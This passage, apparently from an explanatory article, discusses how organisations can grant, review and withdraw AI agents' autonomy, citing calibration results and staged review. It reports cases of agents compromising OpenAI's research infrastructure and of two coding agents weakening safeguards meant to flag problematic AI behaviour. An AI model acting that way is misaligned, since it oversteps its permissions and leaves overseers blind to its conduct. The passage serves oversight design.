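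An organisation could let the agent handle the tasks it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works only if the agent tends to be more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got right, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

It seems more practical to withdraw review by type of action. Utah's plan for prescription renewals reduces doctors' review as the number of patients grows, but a software company can still have a person review one step. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair on its own, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it to the live system.

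Organisations also need a way to take permissions back. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran their training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it moved its Astra model to more secure environments because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Staff could likewise give a demoted agent's work to another agent, so the replacement should have to pass the same tests for that work.

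The agent must also be unable to change the system that monitors it. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If an unattended agent can do that, a fall in reported incidents may only mean that the monitoring has stopped working.
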